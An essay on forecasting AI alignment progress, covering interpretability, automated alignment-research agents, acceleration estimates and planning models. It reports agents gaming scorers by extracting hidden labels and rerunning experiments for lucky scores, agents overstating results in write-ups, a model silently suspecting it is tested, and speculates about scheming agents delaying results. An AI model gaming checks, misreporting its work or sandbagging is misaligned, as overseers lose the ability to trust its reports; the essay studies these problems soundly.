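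Two later studies supported parts of it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-authored, made the technical case. It found that people could describe neurons briefly and predict when they would fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking program and the Bible, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it adds the name "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

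Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another sceptic, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since researchers can understand each part of a model without understanding what the parts do together.

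Size may also be a problem, because a model could use too many neurons for a person to follow even if each one were perfectly readable. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons a model needs for each token, a word or part of a word. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the parts of one model they tested, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

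The new approach also hasn't yet passed the kind of test that sparse autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons don't need labelled examples, so they are useful for problems where none exist yet. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

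### When a field changes its mind about a breakthrough

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in 2022 whether researchers would find a way to break language models into understandable parts by the end of 2024. Most judges in early 2024 would probably have said yes and cited sparse autoencoders. If Cammarata is right, the models were already made of understandable parts, and the obstacle sparse autoencoders removed was mostly a mistake about what the neurons were doing. The answer might still be yes, but the breakthrough would be different and so would its date.

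Written rules for resolving a forecast help only partly. If the question had been whether people would rate a new method's features as clearer than the neurons of one small model, the answer would still be yes today, whatever anyone thinks of superposition. But forecasters care about such a question because they believe a yes will bring the field closer to something useful, and that belief can prove wrong after the question has closed.

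Disagreement over what counts as a breakthrough also makes base rates less certain. Amodei dates the start of this kind of interpretability to 2014. Counting one breakthrough in the 12 years since then gives a hazard rate of 1/12 per year, or a 34% chance of another within five years. Counting both sparse autoencoders and the neuron findings raises the rate to 2/12 and the chance to 57%. The count could also fall to zero if critics persuade the field that neither was a breakthrough.

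The two 2023 papers were a multiple, in Merton's sense, but both groups had made the same assumption about neurons, so their agreement doesn't prove that they had identified the right obstacle. Sparse autoencoders did find usable features, so they weren't an error like the planet Vulcan, which didn't exist. But their arrival was the wrong basis for predicting when a complete scan would be ready.

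### The 2027 goal in December 2026

"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, less than four weeks away, or by its end, almost 13 months away. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced reaching the goal, and the evidence suggests it hasn't reached it.

There has been real progress, some of it in a direction Amodei's essay didn't mention. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words. A third model had to rebuild the activations from the description alone, so a description that left out too much scored badly. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true,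 so the researchers confirmed the finding with other methods.

Amodei's target describes what the tool should do, not how it works, so such a method could help meet it even if sparse autoencoders never do.

It is harder to decide whether a method detects "most" problems, because nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers do know the number when they plant the problems themselves. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Cooney and colleagues' tests of lie detectors showed that even planted secrets can be hard to find.

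The models have also become harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes interpretability more urgent, and it requires a scan to find more without help from written reasoning.

Lindsey's update, from 3 December, describes a change at Anthropic much like the one at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The team used to focus on fully explaining a network by breaking it into parts. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as catching misaligned thoughts that a model doesn't write down. Some of that work may not pay off until the middle of 2028. Two of the leading teams have turned away from complete explanations, just as other researchers have found signs that the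 parts may be easier to read than expected.

Anthropic's shorter-term goals give some idea of how well it predicts its own research. Unlike Amodei's goal, several came with a stated level of confidence. The table shows four that the company set in 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
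| Automated attacks on safeguards that match outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Alignment assessments that get extra information from interpretability | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Retired on 19 October |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | None given | Broadly achieved, by Anthropic's account |

Nobody can calculate a Brier score from these outcomes, because "moderate" isn't a probability, and four goals would be too few anyway. The two research goals with moderate confidence can still be usefully compared. In Anthropic's comparison, its automated attack system beat the best human submissions on 23 of 24 combinations of question and safeguard and tied on the other. This research problem had a clear score, and the company solved it almost three months early.

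The alignment goal had no such score. Anthropic wanted interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", a much lower standard than reliably detecting most problems. By October, all of its recent reports on new models included evidence from interpretability, so it had largely met that part of the goal. But the company hadn't tested its alignment arguments as thoroughly as it had intended, and it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Its roadmap now has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy, but none specifically for alignment.

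## AI agents that do alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic took up the Superalignment team's question of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It gave this problem, and later ten others, to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. OpenAI had planned something similar in 2023. Such agents interest forecasters because a company can set many of them to work on one problem, record every failure and rerun the search, which nobody can do with the history of human discovery.

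### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at almost everything. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they study weak-to-strong supervision, which uses a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and a larger model trains on those labels. At worst, the larger model learns to copy the weak model, mistakes included, but at best the labels bring out abilities it already had, and it does much better than the weak model.

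Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains the usual measure, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak teacher's test score, S is the larger model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where W is 60% and C is 80%, an S of 64.6% gives a PGR of 0.23, and an S of 79.4% gives 0.97.

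This makes the problem outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can calculate a score that shows whether an attempt worked. This is possible only because researchers have the correct labels and hide them from the larger model. Nobody would have correct labels for the most advanced work of a system far beyond human ability. A high PGR is therefore useful evidence only if experiments on small models resemble the real situation closely enough.

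### Nine agents and two researchers

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two team members first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that scored submissions. Within five days, after 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

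The two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and use the test score to choose between methods, which may have inflated the final figure. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing any such method on entirely new data.

They did this with two methods. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the programming results worse. They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It had scored 0.78 in the original search but gained only half a point here, which is within the noise. The method relies on how strongly the larger model already prefers one reply to another, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues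 suspect they asked for the preferences too simply. A PGR of 0.97 in April was clearly not enough to predict when Claude itself would be better aligned, though one failed attempt doesn't show that the methods rarely transfer.

The agents succeeded with many ideas that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method they call "alien" reached 0.75 by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the larger model groups the data internally. The researchers knew the problem well and were only days from seeing the results, but they still misjudged what would work. Popper would have expected forecasts of a discovery's content to go wrong like this. However, the researchers didn't publish their expectations beforehand, so nobody can score them.

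The researchers also failed to predict how the agents would cheat. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code they had to judge and saw whether it worked. Agents also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers blocked the tricks they found, and the agents came up with others.

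### Ten failures in small models

The second experiment, in August 2026, covered alignment failures that already had public benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each failure to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The agent then looked at all the agents' results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

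For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

c = (s − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the model's score before the new training and s its score afterwards. The agents had to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is only 43%. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting another. The evaluator also rejected any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

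| Failure | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | games a score instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | says under pressure what it knows to be false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with harmful requests in disguise | 152 | 67% |
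| Social bias | lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
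| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in longer conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

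These transfer results are much better than those from April. However, the larger models in this comparison were still small, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through the extensive reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model good at other tasks.

In a test closer to real product development, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the score that the researchers then used to compare the two models. Alignment training for a released model also has to cover much more than ten failures.

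### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. However, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

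This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents tested about 150 methods per failure and learned from the results. A fair comparison would give people the same chips and let them revise their ideas. Frontier laboratories may also employ stronger researchers than the 28 who took part.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' lead. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. The human ideas benefit less from luck, because there were at most seven per failure and the researchers ran each three times.

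In another test, the researchers gave 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 other teams choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, a good starting idea from a person seems to add little, at least when the agents have already read the literature such ideas come from.

A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, and the researchers excluded them. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The real figure may be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

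### Extrapolating a run

When a computer can score every attempt, more computing power buys more attempts, and the best score so far can only rise or stay the same. This makes progress within a run fairly easy to extrapolate. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how well this works on 134 scored tasks in science, programming, mathematics and other fields. Five AI models worked on each task for 12 hours, and their average score closely followed the curve

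S(t) = M / (1 + (h/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, M is the score at which the curve levels off, h is the time it takes to reach half of M, and β sets how steep the rise is. With M = 60, h = 2 hours and β = 1, for example, the score is 30 after two hours, 46 after six and a half, and 51 after twelve. The researchers fitted the curve to the first six and a half hours and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was less than one point out of 100.

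But this result is about averages. On single tasks, the agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly, and some scores rose much more smoothly than others. The fit improved steadily as the researchers averaged over more tasks. A laboratory with 100 scored alignment problems could therefore predict its average progress quite well but have little idea when it would solve a particular one, such as building a dependable deception test.

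The August results also show how hard it is to predict progress on one problem from progress on another. The agents tried 221 methods against sycophancy and closed 26% of the gap, but closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking with only 44. A forecaster who relied on how much computing power went into each problem would have wrongly expected more progress on sycophancy. The curve becomes useful only once there is enough early progress to estimate where it will level off.

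Adding agents may not bring breakthroughs forward in proportion. Wen and colleagues hope that thousands of agents could do months of research in hours. But when their nine agents weren't assigned starting directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. Extra agents add little if they all try the same thing. In the August study, however, the variety of ideas was not clearly related to the score, so variety probably matters more for some problems than for others.

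Progress also depends on how long each test takes. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because training took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took two days, five agents would need 60 days to try 150 methods. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

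### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Someone could forecast the score perfectly without knowing whether it measures alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could lead people to release a dangerous system they sincerely believe is safe, even if the agents aren't scheming.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, which people do reliably even if they can't write down the rule they use. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and a panel of them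 would have approved a paper that assumed it.

Some important alignment tasks are of this kind. Researchers can't give a possibly hostile system real power to see what it does, so they test it in safer settings and judge what the results imply. A lie detector's score on a set of test models, for example, can't show whether those models resemble one that has learned to keep secrets on its own.

Human researchers make the same mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

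Errors can also creep in when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and that ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, and that after reading them there is still a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence, and the chance of scheming stays at 50%. The overall chance is then

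0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times as high. Copies of one AI model share their training, so they are more likely than a varied group of people to share such an assumption without anyone noticing.

Scientists usually correct their mistakes eventually, as physicists did with the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that reveals the mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. A forecasting question about whether researchers will have a reliable deception test by 2028 could also resolve yes because everyone believed a mistaken result.

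One reply is that researchers can turn fuzzy tasks into crisp ones by building better measures. Chen and colleagues point out that their study used benchmarks, rather than fallible reviewers, to judge whether a method worked. They propose software that would build a full test from a few transcripts of a new failure, and a model that would learn from earlier generations of AI to predict the next generation's failures. Anthropic suggests that if agents find weak-to-strong methods that work across many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as research planning.

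This reply is convincing for failures people have already seen, because researchers can start from a few transcripts and check a new test against them. The reply is weaker for failures nobody has observed, because there are no examples to check a test against. People still have to choose the benchmarks, but Bowkis and colleagues think that agents will eventually design their own, and that flaws in those benchmarks will spread to every later project that uses them.

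Bowkis and colleagues do suggest some ways to measure progress on the harder tasks. Researchers could give agents the records of a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach the right conclusion. They could also test whether a proposed method of supervision helps non-experts with questions that otherwise only experts can judge. These tests have known answers, so forecasters could write clear resolution criteria for them. Wen and colleagues agree that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can speed up that work too, but probably by less, because people have to decide whether each evaluation is good.

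### How much faster research is getting

Anyone estimating a hazard rate for alignment results needs to know how much AI speeds up research. The best public evidence is about capabilities. METR's staff spent 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

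*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the current pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

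Doubling the rate of AI progress can also require more than doubling the speed of research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in effective compute, the extra computing power that developers would have needed to match a newer model using older algorithms. More chips and better algorithms both raise it. If each used to contribute half of the growth and the supply of chips keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since ½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

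Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation a step further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, assumes that new algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it took four to nine times as much at the start and perhaps takes ten times as much now, because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Dividing the remaining time for an alignment problem by 12 would give a date far too early if the work also needs a lot of computing power.

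*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make a discovery without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new training method. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got a better number by chance, and their write-ups overstated how successful and original the results were.

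This problem had a clear score too, so outcome-gradable problems aren't necessarily easy for agents. The results probably differ from those of Anthropic's studies partly because these agents started from a strong method, while the agents in Anthropic's studies had to beat methods or models that left a lot of room for improvement. The comparison was also hard because Epoch AI chose a human project that had succeeded, and nobody counts the human projects that produced nothing.

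Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, didn't fully match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, in addition to coming up with them. This kind of evidence quickly goes out of date because each new model must be tested on a paper it hasn't seen.

Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory in which people choose the projects and check the results, even if it can't yet replace those people. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from the end of November, describes the current division of labour similarly and adds that research automation could slow down as well as speed up.

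### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how much AI would contribute to AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.) METR's central estimate is well above that range, although its lowest estimates are not.

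In late 2025, members of the LEAP panel predicted AI scores on a set of hard programming problems, as a sign of how useful AI would be for research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert forecast as 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of the 15 problems, so one or two lucky answers could have changed the score a lot, but an error of about five years is hard to explain by luck alone.

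Some people now expect much faster progress than they used to. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's earlier forecasts were too low because he only half trusted a new trend, and in this one he trusts the trend fully. *EdgeBench* reports an even faster trend, with agents' learning speed doubling about every three months, but the models it covers span less than a year.

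All these forecasts are about AI research in general, and most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that alignment research contains more fuzzy work than capabilities research, alignment research will speed up less. Nobody seems to have published a measurement like METR's for alignment alone.

### Predicting one's own agents

Popper's claim that no machine can calculate its own results in advance has practical consequences when a company's own agents make the discoveries. Anthropic could have asked Claude in April which weak-to-strong method would work best, but the only reliable way to find out was to let the agents search. Finding the answer meant making the discovery, just as MacIntyre's forecaster invents the wheel by predicting it.

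Predicting how often a search will succeed is easier than simulating its every step. A company can run the same agents on a problem 30 times and see how often and how quickly they succeed. Automated researchers log all their failures, so a forecaster can measure the hazard rate of discovery, which Merton and other historians of science could only guess at.

However, a measured success rate always comes from a problem that has already been solved, because the first successful run solves it. The forecaster must then apply that rate to an unsolved problem, and the range from 26% to 96% in the August study shows how risky that is.

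A company also partly controls the date of a breakthrough, since it can assign more or fewer agents to a problem. It can therefore make conditional forecasts of the kind Popper accepted, such as what average score its agents will reach with a given budget. Forecasts for several years ahead are harder, because agents in 2027 will help build the agents used in 2028. Popper treated a scientific community as one large predictor, a description that fits thousands of copies of one model better than it fits human scientists.

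Rough estimates from trends are still possible. Anthropic forecasts how its future models will score, and METR used those forecasts in its assessment. But Claude's forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was far too low, which suggests that a model may have no special insight into what its successors will discover.

Automation also weakens the reply to Popper that discoveries don't react to forecasts, because an agent can read a forecast and act on it. If a company tells its agents that a detector should score 0.9 by the end of 2028, they may reach that score by rerunning experiments until one succeeds by chance, as agents did in Anthropic's and Epoch AI's tests. A scheming agent might instead hold back, delaying a result or preventing it. To check a forecast, researchers would need to keep the deciding test away from the agents, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmarks, and have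 an outside team repeat the work.

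## Planning alignment research when the date of success is uncertain

People who can't predict when an alignment breakthrough will happen still have to decide what to work on, whom to hire and when to release a model. Those decisions depend on how likely a solution is to arrive before the AI systems that need it. In 2022, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, made a numerical estimate of that probability.

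### Will the solution come first?

At a meeting in London on the future of AI safety, fourteen people marked on a whiteboard when they each expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. They then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Very few had ever thought about that date, and the few who gave one put it around 2037.

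Apart modeled the date of an alignment solution as a normal distribution centered on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047. A simulation repeatedly drew a random solution date from this distribution and a random AGI date from a Metaculus forecast. The solution came first in 58.73% of draws.

If the AGI date also follows a normal distribution, no simulation is necessary. Let s and a be the central dates for the solution and for AGI, with standard deviations σₛ and σₐ. Then

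P(solution first) = Φ((a − s) / √(σₛ² + σₐ²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. With s = 2037, a = 2040 and both standard deviations at ten years, this is Φ(3/14.1), or about 58%.

So Apart's figure fits an AGI forecast centred near 2040, but its formula refers to "weak AGI", which is defined fairly loosely. According to Rose Hadshar, the Metaculus median on 31 October 2022 was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for a stricter version. Putting 2028 into the formula lowers the answer from 58% to 26%, so the choice of definition affects the answer more than anything the fourteen people drew on the whiteboard.

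The AGI forecasts have since changed a lot. In 2026, the Metaculus medians were September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the stricter version. If we keep Apart's distribution for the solution but rule out the years that have already passed without one, the chance of a solution is about 2% by September 2027 and about 13% by November 2030.

A reader objected at the time that the calculation treats the two dates as independent. They probably aren't, because better AI can help with alignment research, and a slowdown in the whole industry would delay both. A comment on *AI risk microdynamics survey* likewise doubts that researchers will solve alignment independently of AGI. If ρ is the correlation between the two dates, the formula becomes

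P(solution first) = Φ((a − s) / √(σₛ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₛσₐ))

The table applies it to two possible AGI forecasts, with the solution still centred on 2037 and both standard deviations still ten years.

| Correlation | AGI centred on 2040 | AGI centred on 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 25% |

When the dates of AGI and an alignment breakthrough move together, the gap between them varies less, so whichever is expected first becomes more likely to happen first. Correlation therefore helps only if alignment is expected first. For someone who expects AGI in 2034, AI's ability to speed up alignment research isn't reassuring unless it speeds up alignment more than AGI.

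Forecasters who answered the question directly were much less hopeful. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay from April 2022, reports a 10% chance that someone would solve the control problem before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways to keep AI safe, such as limiting what it can do. The median date for AGI was then 2037, the same as Apart's date for the solution, so Apart's method would have given 50%. To get 10% with the same spreads and no correlation, the solution would have to be centred on about 2055. Some time after mid-September 2024, a similar question about weak AGI stood at 1%, according to a list of related questions beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?*

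Apart also used its solution date to adjust estimates of the risk from AGI. It averaged 24 people's estimates of the chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, getting 28.73%, and assumed that a solution would have a 90% chance of working. If AGI arrives in 2037, when there is a 50% chance that the solution is ready, the adjusted risk is 28.73% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 16%. But many of the 24 had presumably already allowed for a solution in their estimates, so the adjustment probably counts the chance of one twice.

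Apart offered all this as a demonstration. It wanted people to measure progress on safety as well as towards AGI, and it suggested a way to decide whether a proposal solves alignment. A panel of 15 experts would estimate how likely the proposal was to make advanced AI improve human life if someone released it within five years, and their average would have to exceed a threshold such as 75% or 95%. Forecasts could at least be resolved using the panel's judgment, though the experts could all be wrong.

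### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Apart's normal distribution assumes people know roughly how much work remains. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems where they don't. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. People may not know whether the work remaining on such a problem is twice or 500 times what they have already done.

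In the model, every problem has a difficulty D, measured in money or researcher-years. The problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches D, and then someone solves it. Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability for D evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that D is as likely to be between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If researchers have already spent z without success, and D could be as high as y, the chance that they succeed by the time total effort reaches w is

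P = ln(w/z) / ln(y/z)

If a problem might need up to 1,000 times the effort so far and researchers double the total effort, w/z is 2 and the chance of success is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%.

Suppose AI makes the new work ten times faster. In the time researchers would have needed to double the total effort, they add ten times the past effort, so w/z is 11 and the chance rises to about 35%.

If half of the work can't go any faster, most of that gain disappears. A year's worth of work then takes six months for the slow half and 0.6 months for the fast half, or 6.6 months in total. So researchers do 1.82 years' worth of work in a year instead of ten. The ratio w/z is 2.82, and the chance is about 15%.

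All these inputs are illustrative, and the table varies the first.

| Most effort the problem could need, as a multiple of past effort | Same speed | Ten times faster | Ten times faster on half the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 52% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 17% | 7% |

Nobody knows the upper limit, but multiplying it by 10,000 only divides each chance by three. The share of the work that AI can't speed up matters more. With a limit of 1,000, a tenfold speed-up gives a 27% chance if only a tenth of the work stays at the old speed. If half does, even infinitely fast AI gives only 16%. A planner would therefore learn more from finding out which parts of alignment research AI can't speed up than from a better estimate of how fast it does the rest.

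The model also implies that the hazard rate falls if a field keeps working at a steady pace. Again with a limit of 1,000 times past effort, a field that has worked for ten years has about a 1.4% chance of success in the next year. After 20 years without success, the chance falls to about 0.8%, because another year adds only a twentieth to total effort. If total effort doubles every year, the chance stays near 10% and slowly rises. This may be why mathematicians solved old conjectures at a roughly constant rate while the number of mathematicians grew exponentially.

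Someone replying to *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulties to follow a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt discusses that distribution as a close alternative, and it also makes the hazard rate fall as effort accumulates. Cotton-Barratt accepts that people often know more than the model assumes, such as that another $100 won't produce fusion power today. Some problems are also impossible, and allowing for that lowers every figure in the table.

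A more serious problem for alignment is that, as Cotton-Barratt points out, nearly all the difficulty may lie in one sub-question, and progress on the others would then barely help.

### Feeling far from a solution

Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first working aeroplane. People have used this story to warn that AGI could arrive with little notice. Some optimists apply it to alignment too, because researchers who don't know how to solve a problem can feel equally stuck whether the solution is one year away or thirty. They add that only about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, so slow progress didn't show that the problem was especially hard.

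The first point is a good reason to distrust despair, but it doesn't make an early solution likely. Wright's estimate, like Rutherford's "moonshine" remark, is famous because it was wrong, so it doesn't provide a base rate. The second point fits Cotton-Barratt's model, in which a small total is easy to double. Critics also reply that capability is easier to find by accident than alignment, because developers can measure it more directly.

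AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally didn't think their field was on track to solve the problem. If feeling stuck is uninformative, that answer deserves less weight. But the researchers also thought existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches poorly, which is harder to dismiss as a mood because it is a judgement about what people are working on.

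### Work that nobody can divide

Nate Soares thinks the slow part of alignment decides the outcome. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year blocks. The other 100 are four blocks that take 25 years each, however many people help.

If AGI is 26 years away, the field has just enough time. Suppose a project completes all 900 parallel years at once but brings AGI forward by two years. Measured in person-years, this is an enormous gain for alignment, but the four long blocks will now finish a year too late. Soares uses this example to argue against researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying that they advance alignment even more.

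He expects theoretical work to be the most serial, because researchers may need concepts that don't exist yet. He thinks the history of mathematics and physics shows that a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation grows up with them and sees what is wrong. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among researchers.

Soares also argues that the best alignment researchers don't "stack". Each follows a different intuition, so a new one starts a new line of work instead of speeding up the others. In his simplest version, every line would succeed after 30 years, and adding people wouldn't make success come sooner.

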